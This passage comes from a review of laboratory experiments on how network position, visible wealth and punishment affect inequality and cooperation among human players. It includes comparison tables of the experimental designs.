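Self-interest outweighed any resentment of richer partners when the two conflicted. In another version, a gift from a richer partner was worth more to the recipient. Players then gave more to richer partners instead of less, and their preference for rich new partners roughly doubled.

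### When the network makes some people rich

In *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks* (Shirado, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2019), 20 players each had 30 units of spare Wi-Fi capacity in each of 15 rounds. They could not use this capacity themselves, but could divide it among their neighbours in any way they liked, and they earned money only from what they received. Players could not change their links, so some were richer only because of where they were on the network.

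The players who earned the most had many neighbours who had few neighbours of their own. If everyone on a star with five leaves gave away everything, the hub would receive 150 units a round and each leaf 6. The researchers tested this with two networks of 15 players that had the same numbers of links but different connections. On the network where the best-connected players were mostly linked to players with few links, they received 838 units on average over the game, and players with a single neighbour received 131. On the other network, the figures were 476 and 270.

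In some of the 20-player sessions, players could also see their neighbours' total earnings, and in others they could see how many links their neighbours had. Neither changed the level of inequality. Players gave more to neighbours who had been generous to them and less to those who had not, and their neighbours' wealth affected their giving much less. This suggests that people may not punish an honest hub for its wealth. However, giving cost nothing in this game, so players had less reason for resentment than in a prisoner's dilemma, and the hub had no temptation to exploit anyone.

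Visible inequality can also make rich people more generous. *Good Samaritans in Networks* (Chiang, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which people could share income with their neighbours. Inequality fell significantly where the very rich and the very poor were linked, which fits the guilt term in Fehr and Schmidt's model. In Nishi and colleagues' experiment, rich defectors could also help poorer neighbours but mostly did not, though they had to help all of their neighbours at once or none.

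### Punishing the poor by mistake

People who see what others contribute but not what they can afford may punish the wrong person. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, in *Invisible Inequality Leads to Punishing the Poor and Rewarding the Rich*, tested this in groups of five rather than on networks. In each of ten rounds, the members received incomes of 55, 19, 13, 9 and 4 units, roughly the proportions of the United States income distribution. They played a public good game with the usual return of 0.4 and then saw one another's contributions. In some groups they could pay one unit to take three from another member, and in others to give someone three.

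The richest members contributed 20.5 of their 55 units on average, or 37 percent. The poorest contributed 2.8 of their 4, or 71 percent. Players punished poorer members more and rewarded richer ones more when incomes were hidden, but did the reverse when incomes were visible.

Players who could not see incomes could not work out one another's earnings. A player who assumed equal incomes would have thought the poorest member was 17.7 units ahead of the richest, because the poorest had contributed that much less. In fact the poorest member was 33.3 units behind. An envious player and a player who cared only about conduct would both have punished the wrong person.

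On a network, a hub's hidden links can cause a similar mistake. An agent looking for unjust success therefore needs to know what a neighbour could have given or earned, as well as what it actually gave or earned.

Visible incomes also raised total contributions and reduced inequality. The final Gini coefficient was 0.17 when incomes were visible and 0.24 when they were hidden. The pattern was similar in another experiment, in which 440 people earned their places in the income distribution by performing a task. Players who could see incomes still punished the rich. The experiment does not show whether they objected to wealth or to stinginess, because the richest members also gave the smallest share of their income.

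Hauser and colleagues found that showing incomes helped cooperation, while Nishi and colleagues found that showing wealth hurt it. The experiments differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that Hauser and colleagues' players could punish or reward one person at a time. In Nishi and colleagues' networks, a player who resented a rich neighbour could withhold help only by defecting on everyone. The experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier supports this explanation, because publishing endowments raised contributions only in groups that could punish. Nobody has tested the explanation by adding punishment to a network with visible wealth.

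### Which conditions make earnings more unequal?

Single experiments on networks are often too small to give reliable results about inequality. Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, pooled 33 cooperation experiments with 96 conditions. They compared the final Gini coefficients of groups that differed in one respect and counted how often inequality was higher in the condition where they expected it to be.

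| Condition expected to raise inequality | Compared with | Comparisons with higher inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered network, where neighbours are often linked to one another | More random network | 8 of 9 |
| Fixed links | Links reshuffled at random | 7 of 7 |
| Fixed links | Links that players choose | 14 of 20 |
| Players can punish | No punishment | 10 of 11 |
| Players can see others' past behaviour | No such information | 9 of 15 |

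The counts for clustering, reshuffled links and punishment are statistically significant. The count for links that players choose is just short of significance, but becomes significant when the results of another published study are added. The count for past behaviour could easily be due to chance.

Groups with punishment ended up less equal, which is surprising if people punish to make payoffs more equal, as Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers do. Poorer players punished more in all 11 conditions with punishment, as envy would predict. This could explain the inequality, since punishing made them poorer still, but Tsvetkova and colleagues could not tell whether being poor made people punish or punishing made them poor. Players who punished more were not consistently more cooperative, which fits badly with Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers, who both contribute and punish.

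Counting only the direction of each difference leaves out its size and the number of people who took part. The 11 comparisons for punishment come from only eight experiments, some of which used the same control group more than once, so they are not fully independent. In all eight, people played in pairs or small closed groups, so the experiments provide little evidence about punishment between neighbours who also deal with different people.

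In the pooled data, wealth was also a poor indicator of how a player had behaved. On networks with fixed links, the richest players were sometimes cooperators surrounded by other cooperators and sometimes defectors who had exploited their neighbours.

### Exploiting someone out of sight

Agents that punish unjust success have the most difficulty with a neighbour who treats them well but exploits someone else. The designs of these experiments make it impossible to test how people respond to such a neighbour.

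| Experiment | Players per network or group | What players could learn about a neighbour | How they could act against one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and He | 4 | Payoff | No way |
| Nishi and colleagues | About 17 | Last move, and wealth in half the sessions | Cut the link |
| Ando and colleagues | 6 | Last move, wealth and links to other neighbours | Cut the link |
| Melamed and colleagues | About 27 | Gift and wealth | Cut the link |
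| Shirado and colleagues | 20 | Gift, and sometimes earnings or number of links | Give less |
| Hauser and colleagues | 5 | Contribution, and income in half the groups | Punish, or withhold a reward |

In the first four experiments, each player made one choice per round for all her neighbours, so anyone who cooperated with one neighbour cooperated with all of them. Shirado and colleagues' players could favour some neighbours over others, but they did not see what their neighbours gave to anyone else. Hauser and colleagues' players could punish, but everyone in a group shared one project and saw every contribution.

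When players in Nishi and colleagues' experiment chose new partners, they saw how a candidate had last treated others and preferred cooperators. But a player who expects a defector to defect again has a selfish reason to avoid him, whether or not she cares about the people he exploited. People in Zhou and colleagues' task paid to punish an unfair stranger, but they had seen exactly what he did. On a network, a player would first have to find out how a neighbour had treated others, and might then have to act against him even though he had always cooperated with her.
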